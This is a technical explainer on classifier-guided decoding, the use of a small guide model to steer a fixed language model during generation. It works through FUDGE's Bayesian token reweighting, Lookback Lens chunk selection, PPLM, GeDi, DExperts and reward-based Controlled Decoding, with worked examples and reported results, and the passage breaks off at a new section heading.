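# Classifier-Guided Decoding: From Token Reweighting in FUDGE to Chunk Selection by Attention

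## What is classifier-guided decoding?

Classifier-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model, the generator, while it writes. The generator's weights stay fixed. A second, usually much smaller model, the guide, scores possible continuations, and those scores change what the generator writes next. Researchers have used these methods to make translations more formal, make verse scan and rhyme, keep text on topic, and limit summaries to what their source documents support.

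A summary of a news story illustrates the last of these uses. The BBC's *Beyonce named top-earning woman in music, beating Taylor Swift* reports Forbes magazine's estimates of what musicians earned in the year to June 2014. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, summarise the story. The model wrote that Beyoncé had topped the list, "earning an estimated $100m (£64m) in the past year". The text it had received gave her average takings per city, $2.4m, and the yearly earnings of several other singers, but no yearly total for Beyoncé.

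The published story does give a total, more than $115m (£72m), but only in its opening sentence, which the model never received. The story came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built it, in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, by removing each article's introductory sentence and using it as the reference summary. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) objects that these first lines can hold information missing from the rest of the article, as in the Beyoncé story. So the $100m was both false and unsupported by the document. Had the model written $115m, from memory or by luck, the figure would have been true but still unsupported. The lack of support makes the $100m a contextual hallucination, which is generated content that the supplied document or conversation does not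 support. Such errors are common in models of this size. When Chuang and colleagues had the same model summarise 1,000 articles from another news collection, OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, passed only 49.6% of the summaries.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the prefix, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a likelier continuation. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For a token v with logit z(v):

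P(v | prefix) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over every token u in the vocabulary

The result is the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text X with tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, P(X) = Π P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

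Decoding means picking tokens from these distributions. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is simple and repeatable, but *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that it can miss a very probable phrase that begins with a less probable word. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are usually adjusted by two settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. A value below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a value above 1 flattens it. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Chuang and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.9 and a p of 0.95.

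Suppose that the summary has reached "earning an estimated $" and that the vocabulary has shrunk to four tokens. With invented logits, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.9 | After top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 65.7% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| 80 | 2 | 24.2% | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 30 | 1 | 8.9% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2.4 | −1 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |

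Greedy decoding writes "100" every time. Sampling sometimes writes "80" or "30", which have no more support in the article than "100" does. Top-p sampling removes the only number that could begin a supported phrase, "2.4m per city". This is expected because the probabilities reflect what usually follows such words, which is often a yearly total in round millions, whether or not the article gives one.

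A guide could avoid this error by raising the probability of "2.4", provided the token is still among the candidates, or by steering the summary away from "earning an estimated" before the phrase is complete. The guided run of the real example did the latter. *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the Lookback Lens work, reproduces some of the continuations the guide scored. The guide gave 0.05 out of 1 to a continuation with $100m in it, 0.12 to one with $80m, and 0.94 to one that moved on to endorsement deals and a surprise album. The resulting summary cites the $2.4m per city and no yearly total, so it avoids the invented sum. Read strictly, though, it credits the deals and the album for the takings per city, whereas the article credits them for the top spot on the list.

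### Attention and the cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in a vector for every token, called its hidden state, and computes a new one. Within each layer, several attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's hidden state. It compares the query at the current position with the key of every token up to that point, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the value vectors.

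Each head therefore produces one row of attention weights at each step, with one weight for each token so far. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, so each step produces 1,024 rows. In the Beyoncé example, a row covers the instructions, the article and the summary so far. If the weights on the article add up to 0.7, that head drew 70% of its mixture from the article at that step. Another head at the same step may have drawn almost everything from the last few words of the summary.

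*LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting misbehaviour from attention maps, explains that the row of attention weights behind a given token comes from the position before it. The generator computes the weights, then the logits, and then the software picks a token, so the weights are the same whichever token it picks.

Each new token requires one forward pass, a run of the whole calculation from the bottom layer to the top. The passes must run in sequence because each depends on the token produced by the previous one, so generation time grows with both the length of the text and the size of the model. It would grow much faster without a cache, which stores the keys and values of the prefix. These do not change as the text gets longer, because in this kind of generator no token's vectors depend on later tokens. Each pass therefore computes new vectors only for the newest token.

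The cache also reduces the computation needed to try out alternatives. Eight continuations of the same summary can share the stored work on the article, which is usually by far the longest part of the input, but each continuation needs its own passes for its new tokens. A method that keeps only one of the eight must still generate them all, although a graphics processor can reduce the delay by running them side by side.

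### Sampling text that has an attribute

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), the standard example of guidance at the level of single tokens, defines the task as follows. A generator samples from P(X), a distribution over texts, but the user wants samples from P(X | a), the distribution over texts that have an attribute a. If there is an input, such as a Spanish sentence to translate or an article to summarise, both distributions also depend on it.

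If every text either has the attribute or lacks it, the target assigns probability zero to texts without it and P(X) / P(a) to each text with it, where P(a) is the share of the generator's output that has the attribute. Dividing by the same P(a) everywhere preserves the relative odds of any two acceptable texts. This is the mathematical version of a requirement that Yang and Klein also state in plain terms, that a formal English translation is no use if it has lost the meaning of the Spanish.

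The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang et al., 2024) separates control over form and vocabulary, such as length, layout and required or forbidden words, from control over sentiment, style, topic and safety. The definition covers both kinds of attribute, as well as whether a source document supports the text. The attribute is always a property of the finished text, but a guide that works during decoding has access only to a prefix.

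Rejection sampling follows directly from the definition. It samples a whole text, keeps it if it passes a check for the attribute, and otherwise starts again. With a perfect checker, its output follows P(X | a) exactly. It takes 1 / P(a) attempts on average, which is two if half of all texts have the attribute and a thousand if one text in a thousand has it. At 40 tokens per text, a thousand attempts take 40,000 forward passes to produce one usable text.

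Some attributes are that rare. Yang and Klein gave GPT2-Medium, an older OpenAI model, the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and looked for a second line that kept the metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. Without guidance, the model failed all 154 times. That result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%, so rejection sampling would need an average of at least about fifty attempts per couplet, and possibly far more. Most of that work is avoidable, because rejection sampling generates the whole line before checking it, even if the metre breaks at the third syllable. A program can at least check verse quickly and exactly by counting syllables and looking up rhymes, but there is no comparable way to check whether an article supports a summary.

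Asking for the attribute in the prompt takes almost no effort and makes sense as a first attempt. But Wang and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift the results, and the LLaMA-2 summaries failed about half the time even though the prompts asked for correct ones. Another option is fine-tuning, which means training the generator further on examples that have the attribute. This takes a great deal of computing for models with tens of billions of parameters, and each further attribute may need its own training run. Yang and Klein add that the generator also learns whatever else distinguishes the training examples, so a model tuned on formal text from contracts may begin to write about everything as if it were a contract. A guide doesn't change the generator, and users can add it, remove it or combine it with other guides. However, it requires extra computing on every use, while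 fine-tuning requires a lot once, and Yang and Klein concede that their method cannot guarantee the attribute in every output.

### Three choices

The field's terminology is not settled. Liang and colleagues list FUDGE under classifier guidance. Wang and colleagues treat classifier-guided decoding as one branch of guided decoding and put FUDGE in the neighbouring branch, which they call heuristic-guided. Liang and colleagues' label fits better because FUDGE uses a trained classifier for scoring, but the choice of label matters little. Three design choices describe the methods more exactly than either set of labels.

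One difference between guides is what they take as input. The generator's text is the easiest input to obtain, and a guide that uses only text can work with a new generator without retraining, as long as both models split text into the same tokens. Other guides use the generator's hidden states or attention weights, which may contain information about how it produced the text that the text alone doesn't reveal. These guides require access to the model's internals. Because each is trained on the layers and heads of one particular model, it needs retraining or some kind of translation before it can work with another.

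Methods also differ in what the guide acts on. In token-level reweighting, the guide's scores change the probability of each candidate next token. In chunk selection, the generator samples several continuations of a few tokens each, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. A guide can also change the generator's internal activations. PPLM, an earlier method that Yang and Klein use as a baseline, uses gradients from a small classifier to shift these activations before the generator produces the next token.

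The remaining choice is how often the guide acts, which determines how much it has to predict. A guide that acts at every token must estimate from a partial text how the finished text will turn out. A guide that acts on chunks of eight tokens acts an eighth as often and has a little more text to score, but rejecting a chunk discards the tokens generated for it. Rejection sampling is the extreme case. It checks only the complete text, so the guide has nothing to predict, but each rejection discards the whole text.

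FUDGE uses a classifier that takes text as input. At every step, it multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the desired attribute. Lookback Lens Guided Decoding uses a classifier whose input is a ratio computed from attention weights, comparing attention to the supplied document with attention to the text generated so far. It samples several candidates for each chunk of text and keeps the one the classifier scores highest.

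## How does FUDGE use a classifier to choose each token?

After FUDGE (short for Future Discriminators for Generation) has multiplied each candidate token's probability by the guide's score, the software rescales the products so that they sum to 1 and samples from the result. Yang and Klein derive the rule from Bayes' theorem. For an attribute a and a candidate token v:

P(v | prefix, a) = P(a | prefix + v) × P(v | prefix) / P(a | prefix)

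The left side is the distribution the user wants, the next-token distribution of a generator whose texts all have the attribute. On the right, P(v | prefix) is the generator's ordinary output and P(a | prefix + v) comes from the guide. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the scores are rescaled to sum to 1. P(v | prefix, a) is therefore proportional to P(a | prefix + v) × P(v | prefix).

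Suppose a translation has reached "Do you", the attribute is formality, and only three tokens can follow. With invented numbers, one step looks like this:

| Next token | Generator's probability | Guide's score | Product | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.51 |
| wanna | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| prefer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.46 |

The probability of "wanna" falls nearly to zero, because hardly any text that contains it is formal. The probability of "prefer" more than doubles, but "want" stays slightly more likely because it started out much more likely. Only the ratios between the guide's scores matter, so halving all three would not change the final probabilities. In practice the software adds the logarithm of each score to the token's logit before the softmax, which gives the same result and avoids multiplying very small numbers.

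The products sum to 0.395. If the guide is perfect, this is the probability that a text beginning "Do you" turns out formal when the generator continues it without guidance, which is the guide's own score for "Do you" and the denominator in the formula. Because of this identity, choosing tokens one at a time gives the right distribution over whole texts. A perfectly guided generator writes a text of three tokens with probability

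[P(x₁) · P(a | x₁) / P(a)] × [P(x₂ | x₁) · P(a | x₁x₂) / P(a | x₁)] × [P(x₃ | x₁x₂) · P(a | x₁x₂x₃) / P(a | x₁x₂)]

Each of the guide's scores appears in the numerator of one bracket and the denominator of the next, so they all cancel except P(a) at the start and P(a | x₁x₂x₃) at the end. This leaves P(X) · P(a | X) / P(a), which equals P(X | a). The same cancellation works at any length. A perfect guide would therefore generate each text with exactly the same probability as rejection sampling, without discarding any text.

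A guide can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy generator that picks A, B or C at random at every step, and the desired attribute is that the text contains no C. For a text of 40 letters, rejection sampling would need about 11 million attempts on average. A perfect guide gives zero to any prefix that contains a C and equal scores to A and B, so the first attempt succeeds. The same paper notes that computing the true scores is usually intractable for real text, so the guide has to be an estimate learned from examples.

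### Training on unfinished text

The training data are finished texts, each labeled 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Yang and Klein cut each text after every token and give each resulting prefix the label of the full text. A formal sentence of twelve tokens becomes twelve training examples, all labeled formal, even though the first may be only the word "Do".

This labelling makes sense even though "Do" is neither formal nor informal, because the same prefix occurs in many texts, some of which end up formal and some not. If "Do you want" begins ten training texts and four are formal, the classifier is trained on the same input labelled 1 four times and 0 six times, and the prediction that minimises its loss is 0.40. It therefore learns how often texts that begin this way have the attribute, which is the quantity in the formula. Most long prefixes occur only once, so the classifier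 has to generalise from similar ones.

A classifier trained only on finished texts may give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove this for reward models, which are trained on pairs of texts to predict which one people prefer, in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. If all the training texts are complete, the model can assign any value to an incomplete text and still fit its data. In their extreme example, a reward model gives zero to every prefix and the full reward at the last token. Guidance from this model would not change the generator's probabilities for any token before the last. Their remedy is close to FUDGE's. They train on prefixes as well as full texts, and give each prefix the "preferred" or "not preferred" label of its full text.

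Predicting the ending matters most when the best next token does not itself show the attribute. In one of Yang and Klein's experiments, the attribute was the topic of space, represented by a list of space words. One guided text described "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list, but "Earth" was, and a text that mentions a "mysterious ship" can easily go on to mention Earth. A method that rewards only the next word would not favour "ship". The simplest such method adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every word on the list, and in the same experiment it often collapsed into repeating the list.

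In another example, from the couplets, the guided line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, and it ended "That's pretty clear." "Clear" would already have made sense as the eighth syllable, but adding "pretty" moved it to the tenth. Single examples like these can't show that the guide was responsible, since the generator might have written either phrase unaided. They do illustrate the kind of choice that a guide can favour only if it scores how the text is likely to continue, rather than just the text so far.

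### What makes it affordable

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the formula requires a guide score for each of them at every step. In practice, FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens that the generator ranks highest and gives the rest a probability of zero. Its guides are small LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, with three layers of 300 units. FUDGE took at most 15 minutes per test set on a single graphics card, while PPLM, which has to compute gradients through the generator, took a few hours on the topic experiment.

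The guide and the generator must split text into the same tokens. The guide scores the prefix plus one candidate token. If the generator's candidate is "wan" but the guide's vocabulary contains only "want" and "wanna", the guide is scoring an input that never appeared in its training. FUDGE needs access only to the generator's logits, not its weights or hidden states, but commercial services often don't provide even the logits.

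### Several attributes at once

To steer toward two attributes, the software adds the logarithms of both guides' scores to each logit. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which is correct if the attributes are independent given the prefix. Suppose two guides each give a candidate 0.5. The chance of getting both attributes is 0.25 if they are independent, 0.5 if they always occur together, and zero if they exclude each other, but multiplying gives 0.25 in every case. The error does no harm if it is the same factor for all candidates, because rescaling cancels it. It distorts the choice when some tokens make the attributes compatible and others bring them into conflict.

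For the couplets, Yang and Klein used three classifiers, one each for metre, rhyme and ending a sentence, and argued that these properties should be roughly independent. They used a looser rule for topics because a text about space doesn't have to contain every word on a list of space words. For each listed word, FUDGE estimates the log-probability that it will appear later in the text. It then adds these up and scales the total as if the text had to contain four words picked at random from the list.

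Later users have changed how they combine scores. Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, steered Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct towards grammatical constructions that a learner should practise, with one guide per construction. They used the highest score instead of the sum, because most constructions are only a few words long and a sentence can usually develop only one at a time. The guided replies included 59.3% of the requested constructions. A hybrid of FUDGE and fine-tuning from the same project averaged 64%, according to McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*. Its success rate fell from 87% with one construction to 50% with six. Some of that drop would probably occur however the scores were combined, since a short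 reply has little room for six constructions.

### The 2021 experiments

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on couplet completion, topic control and translation. Without guidance, GPT2-Medium correctly completed none of the 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. They trained FUDGE's classifiers on 10 million texts generated by GPT2-Medium, which contained essentially no correct couplets. With FUDGE, the model completed 44% of the Shakespeare couplets correctly, compared with 21% when it was fine-tuned on similar data and 0% with PPLM.

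The gap between FUDGE and fine-tuning is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). PPLM failed because its classifiers, which take the generator's last hidden layer as input, predicted metre and rhyme very badly. Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from that layer. FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself as input instead.

FUDGE's lines averaged 0.44 on a grammar classifier, down from 0.52 for the unguided lines, and were less predictable to another language model. Shakespeare's lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, because it rejects loose rhymes and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary. Matching Shakespeare on this measure therefore means little. Verse is also unusually easy to enforce. Yang and Klein note that a program could succeed every time by forbidding any word that breaks the metre or rhyme. They left this option out because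 topic and formality can't be checked this way.

The topic experiment covered seven topics and 20 opening phrases, with three texts of 80 tokens for each combination, or 420 texts per method. A method could score well on a count of listed words just by repeating them, so the main measure was how many related words that were not on the list appeared in each text. FUDGE averaged 0.59 such words per text, PPLM 0.48, the fine-tuned model 0.28 and the unguided model 0.22. Even FUDGE's average is low, since it means that at least 41% of its texts contained none of these related words, and its lead over PPLM is only modestly significant (p = 0.04).

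The difference between the two methods was clearer in human ratings. Three crowdworkers compared each pair of texts and marked 74% of FUDGE's and 45% of PPLM's as on topic. Fluency ratings were about equal, at 4.16 out of 5 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM.

Yang and Klein also used this task to test the 200-token cut-off. The average number of related words was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. Going from 200 to 400 doubled the guide's work but added almost no related words, and the measures of text quality showed no consistent trend. This is plausible for a topic, since there are many ways to stay on it and some are always among the likelier tokens. A cut-off of 200 may not be enough for an attribute that depends on one particular unlikely word.

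In the translation experiment, the generator translated transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into English, and the guiding classifier favoured formal English. This classifier was trained on English sentences about entertainment and music, labelled for formality. A second classifier, trained on sentences about family and relationships, measured how formal the translations were. The experiment used BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100, to check that the translations kept the original meaning.

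| Translation model | BLEU, unguided | BLEU, FUDGE | Formality, unguided | Formality, FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned on the conversations | 16.98 | 17.96 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Tuned on the conversations | 22.03 | 22.18 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The gains in formality are small but statistically reliable, and they don't lower BLEU. Many of the changes only add capitals or punctuation, though in one case guidance turned "Ah, in my, in England, for example" into "Ah, in England, for example". Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality much more, to 0.96 or higher, but BLEU fell below 10 because the rewriting lost the meaning. This comparison supports keeping the generator's probabilities in the formula, since the guide can then only shift the choice among tokens that are already likely under the translation model.

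These results are from 2021 and used small generators that could not follow instructions, so the margins are weak evidence about current models. The method still works on much larger ones. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a guide that favoured simple Japanese and a cut-off of 50 candidates. Students of Japanese understood 83.3% of the guided replies, against 39.4% when the model was only prompted to use simple language. The study had six participants and 36 replies per method, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also replaced Bayes' rule with a weighted average of the two models' logits, with a weight of 0.8 on the guide. They could not run FUDGE on GPT-4 because the method requires the full output distribution.

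### From probabilities to rewards

Many desirable properties, such as helpfulness, are matters of degree, and a reward model expresses the degree as a number. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extends token-level guidance to such scores using a value function. The value of a prefix, V(prefix), is the expected score of the finished text if the generator completes it from there. If texts with the attribute score 1 and all others score 0, the value is P(a | prefix), so a FUDGE guide estimates a value function.

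With rewards, Bayes' theorem no longer fixes how far guidance should go. Mudgal and colleagues balance the reward against the KL divergence, which measures how far the guided distribution has moved from the generator's own. For a guided distribution π over the next token, it is Σ π(v) · ln(π(v) / P(v | prefix)). It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and in the "Do you" example it comes to 0.30 nats. At each step the aim is to maximise

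λ × (expected value after the next token − value now) − KL divergence

where λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Exactly one distribution achieves this:

π(v) ∝ P(v | prefix) × exp(λ · V(prefix + v))

To prove this, we call the rescaled right-hand side q and rewrite the objective as minus the KL divergence of π from q, plus a term that doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match, so the best π is q.

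Their other theorem shows that, under some regularity conditions, training a guide converges to the best available approximation of the value function. They train the guide by minimising the squared difference between its score for each prefix and the reward of the finished text. The value of a prefix is defined as the average reward over the generator's own continuations, so although each target is noisy, the average gradient is the same as if the targets were the true values. The regularity conditions simplify the proof, but large networks may not satisfy them.

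The generator itself must write the training texts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) makes the same point about FUDGE's original loss, which is cross-entropy instead of squared error. For labels of 0 and 1, the average label minimises both losses, so a perfect guide would learn the same thing from either.

The two decoding rules do differ, even with the same perfect guide. FUDGE multiplies by the probability p, while Controlled Decoding multiplies by exp(λp). Here are both on the earlier example:

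| Next token | Guide's score | FUDGE | Controlled Decoding, λ = 1 | Controlled Decoding, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| wanna | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| prefer | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

No value of λ makes Controlled Decoding reproduce FUDGE's column, because FUDGE compares two tokens by the ratio of their scores and Controlled Decoding by the difference. This matters most for rare attributes. If one token gives a 0.1% chance of success and another gives 1%, FUDGE weights the second ten times as heavily, while Controlled Decoding with λ = 5 weights it less than 5% more heavily. FUDGE also rules out a token that makes the attribute impossible, whereas Controlled Decoding's exponential always leaves it some probability.

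The reward can also be the logarithm of a classifier's probability, as Mudgal and colleagues chose for helpfulness and harmlessness. The rule averages the logarithms over possible endings before exponentiating, so with λ = 1 it weights a token by the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of their ordinary average. If a token leads to two equally likely endings, which the classifier scores at 0.9 and 0.1, the average probability is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. The rule therefore penalises the token for its uncertain outcome.

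*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that exponentiating an expected reward can favour the wrong choice. In its example, a generator chooses between two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1, while the right earns 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so Controlled Decoding favours the left, and does so more strongly as λ grows. But guidance continues after this choice, and a strong guide would steer almost every text on the right branch to the reward of 1. The expected reward ignores this because it assumes that the generator finishes the text unguided.

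To get the best balance of reward and KL divergence over whole texts, the correct weight for a token is the average of the exponentiated reward. When λ = 10 and the two branches start with equal probability, Controlled Decoding goes left 62% of the time, whereas the correct rule does so 0.25% of the time. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective differs from one for whole texts.

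FUDGE avoids this problem when the attribute is either present or absent. The correct weight for a 0-or-1 reward is 1 + p(e^λ − 1), and as λ grows it becomes proportional to p, which is FUDGE's rule. Zhou and colleagues compared their method, Q♯, with Controlled Decoding on mathematics problems and found a larger difference in KL divergence than in accuracy. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy was 69.1% unguided, 77.8% with Controlled Decoding and 78.4% with Q♯. The KL divergence was 6.39 for Controlled Decoding and 2.65 for Q♯. The two guides were also trained differently, so the decoding rule may not account for the whole gap.

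### Where the errors come from

FUDGE's rule is exact only if the guide is perfect, and real guides can be quite poor. Each prefix in the training data comes with the outcome of only one continuation, which is a noisy signal. Mudgal and colleagues trained a guide in FUDGE's manner to predict a reward model's scores, then tested both on pairs of finished replies that people had compared. The reward model matched the human preference on 70.9% of the pairs and the guide on 62.9%, even though the replies were finished and the guide had no further text to predict. A guide trained by another method, in which each prefix's target is the average score one token later, did about as well, at 63.1%.

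Small errors in the guide can also add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues return to the three-letter example, this time with a guide whose score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is A. The generator then picks A about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 400 letters has about 210 As instead of the expected 200, a shift about as large as ordinary chance variation. In a text of 10,000 letters, the excess is nearly five times the chance variation, and the distribution of guided texts hardly resembles the target. The texts all still have the attribute, since none contains a C, but the error has changed their relative odds, which the method was supposed to preserve.

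The errors accumulate because the guide's scores no longer cancel from one token to the next. They cancel only if the score for a prefix equals the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities, and scores estimated separately may not meet this condition. When they do, they are exactly right for some slightly different attribute, and the guide's errors do not grow with length.

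The timing of a guide's scores can matter as much as their accuracy. In another example from the same paper, the scores are exact but one token late, so they reflect the prefix without the candidate. Every candidate then receives the same score, the scores cancel in the rescaling, and the guide has no effect. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm that can delete the last token as well as add a new one, so it can use a late or inaccurate score to correct an earlier choice. If an exact check of the finished text is available, the algorithm's output converges to the right distribution despite moderate errors along the way, but the number of steps grows at least with the square of the text's length.

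Pruning gives every token outside the top 200 a probability of zero, however high its score would have been. In the couplet and topic experiments, Yang and Klein also sampled from only the ten most probable tokens, and in the translation experiment they always took the most probable one. None of these procedures samples exactly from P(X | a), even with a perfect guide.

The remaining error comes from the training text. The formula requires the probability that *this generator's* continuation will have the attribute. The couplet and topic guides were trained on GPT2-Medium's own output, but the formality guide was trained on sentences written by people, so it estimated the probability that a person's continuation would be formal. If people who begin a sentence with "Do you want" continue formally 40% of the time and the translation model does so 70% of the time, a guide that fits its training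 data perfectly will output 40% when the correct value for that model is 70%.

Guidance produces prefixes that the generator would rarely write alone, so even a guide trained on the generator's own text receives unfamiliar input when it is used. To reduce this mismatch, Zhou and colleagues run the guided generator up to a random point, let the unguided generator finish the text, and add the results to the training data. A second round of this process raised accuracy on held-out problems from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K, and from 67.4% to 68.5% on a harder set of competition problems.

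## How do other token-level methods read and apply their classifiers?

FUDGE runs a small text classifier once for every candidate token. Other token-level methods get their classifier scores in different ways, which affects their speed and how much of the vocabulary they can cover. They also use different rules to turn those scores into probabilities.

### Gradients through the generator's cache

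PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) predates FUDGE and acts inside the generator. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached small classifiers to the hidden states of GPT2-Medium, which has 345 million parameters. Each classifier can be a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. For topics, a list of words can replace the classifier and needs no training.

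At each step the generator first runs as usual, and the classifier estimates the log-probability of the attribute from the hidden states. The software then computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the cached keys and values would raise this estimate fastest, and moves the cache a little way in that direction:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log P(a | H + ΔH)

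Here H is the cache, ΔH is the accumulated change, which starts at zero, α is the step size, and γ sets how strongly the update is normalised. After 3 to 10 updates, the generator runs again with the altered cache to produce a new next-token distribution. The method changes only the cache because earlier tokens affect later ones entirely through it. Dathathri and colleagues describe the changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

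Classifier-guided decoding has used the generator's internal states since at least 2019. In 2024, Lookback Lens used attention weights instead of hidden states, and selected among samples instead of taking gradient steps.

Without a check, PPLM's updates soon produce unnatural text that satisfies the classifier. To guard against this, the updates also lower the KL divergence between the altered and original distributions, and PPLM samples from a weighted geometric mean of the two. The altered distribution usually gets a weight of 0.8 to 0.95.

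Every update requires a forward and a backward pass through the generator, which makes PPLM slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) timed it on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Unguided generation took 0.060 seconds per token, and PPLM with ten updates took 3.116 seconds, about 52 times as long. PPLM was also far slower than FUDGE, yet Yang and Klein point out that it optimises the attribute for the text up to the next token and does not predict how the text will end.

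### Language models as classifiers

To score GPT-2's whole vocabulary with an ordinary classifier, the software would have to run it about 50,000 times per step. GeDi needs only two passes because its guide is itself a language model. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-Medium on labelled texts, each paired with a control code such as "positive" or "negative". The model learned to predict the next token for each class. One pass with each code gives the probability of every candidate under both classes, and Bayes' theorem turns these into a score. For a desired class c and its opposite c̄:

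P(c | prefix + v) = P(c) · P(prefix + v | c) / [P(c) · P(prefix + v | c) + P(c̄) · P(prefix + v | c̄)]

Suppose the guide learned from film reviews and the prefix so far fits both classes equally well. With invented numbers:

| Next token | Probability after "positive" | Probability after "negative" | Guide's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| moving | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
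| dull | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

"Cinematic" is common in both positive and negative film reviews, so it gets a neutral score. Scoring such words as neutral lets the film-review model guide other kinds of text. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from this model, it tended to turn any opening into a film review, but when they used it to guide GPT2-XL, it controlled the tone of book passages that still read like books.

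With ideal training, GeDi's score equals the quantity that FUDGE estimates, which is the share of texts with a given beginning that belong to the class. GeDi doesn't need a separate set of truncated texts, because a language model already learns to predict the next token at every position.

Krause and colleagues departed from the formula in several ways. They added a classification loss to the training. They also raised the probability of the text under each class to the power α/t, where t is its length in tokens and α is a learned constant, which they found more robust for texts of varying length. One likely reason is that evidence otherwise accumulates as the text grows. If a long prefix already favours "positive" by a million to one, a token that is ten times as common in negative texts still scores 0.99999, and guidance has almost no effect. Krause and colleagues also raised the final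 score to a power above 1 and removed many low-scoring tokens.

GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times as long as unguided generation but more than 30 times faster than PPLM. Human raters judged its sentiment control slightly stronger than PPLM's.

DExperts, a 2021 method whose name stands for Decoding-time Experts, compares two separate language models. Its developers fine-tuned one, the expert, on text with the attribute and the other, the anti-expert, on text without it. At each step, the software adds the difference between their logits to the generator's own:

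guided logit of v = z(v) + α · (z⁺(v) − z⁻(v))

The contrast in this method amounts to a classifier, although Wang and colleagues list the method under contrastive decoding, separately from classifier guidance. After the softmax, the rule multiplies the generator's probability for token v by (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α. If the two models exactly matched the generator's distributions over texts with and without the attribute, Bayes' theorem would make the ratio P⁺(v) / P⁻(v) proportional to the odds p / (1 − p), where p is a perfect FUDGE guide's score for v.

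FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's score p, while DExperts at α = 1 multiplies it by the odds, p/(1 − p). The two rules nearly agree when p is small, but the odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. In the "Do you" example, "want", "wanna" and "prefer" had scores of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.90. Multiplying by the odds gives "prefer" a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.46 under FUDGE. DExperts therefore steers harder than Bayes' theorem requires, even at α = 1. It needs only logits, but it must run three language models for every token.

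### Ordinary classifiers and the cost of rereading

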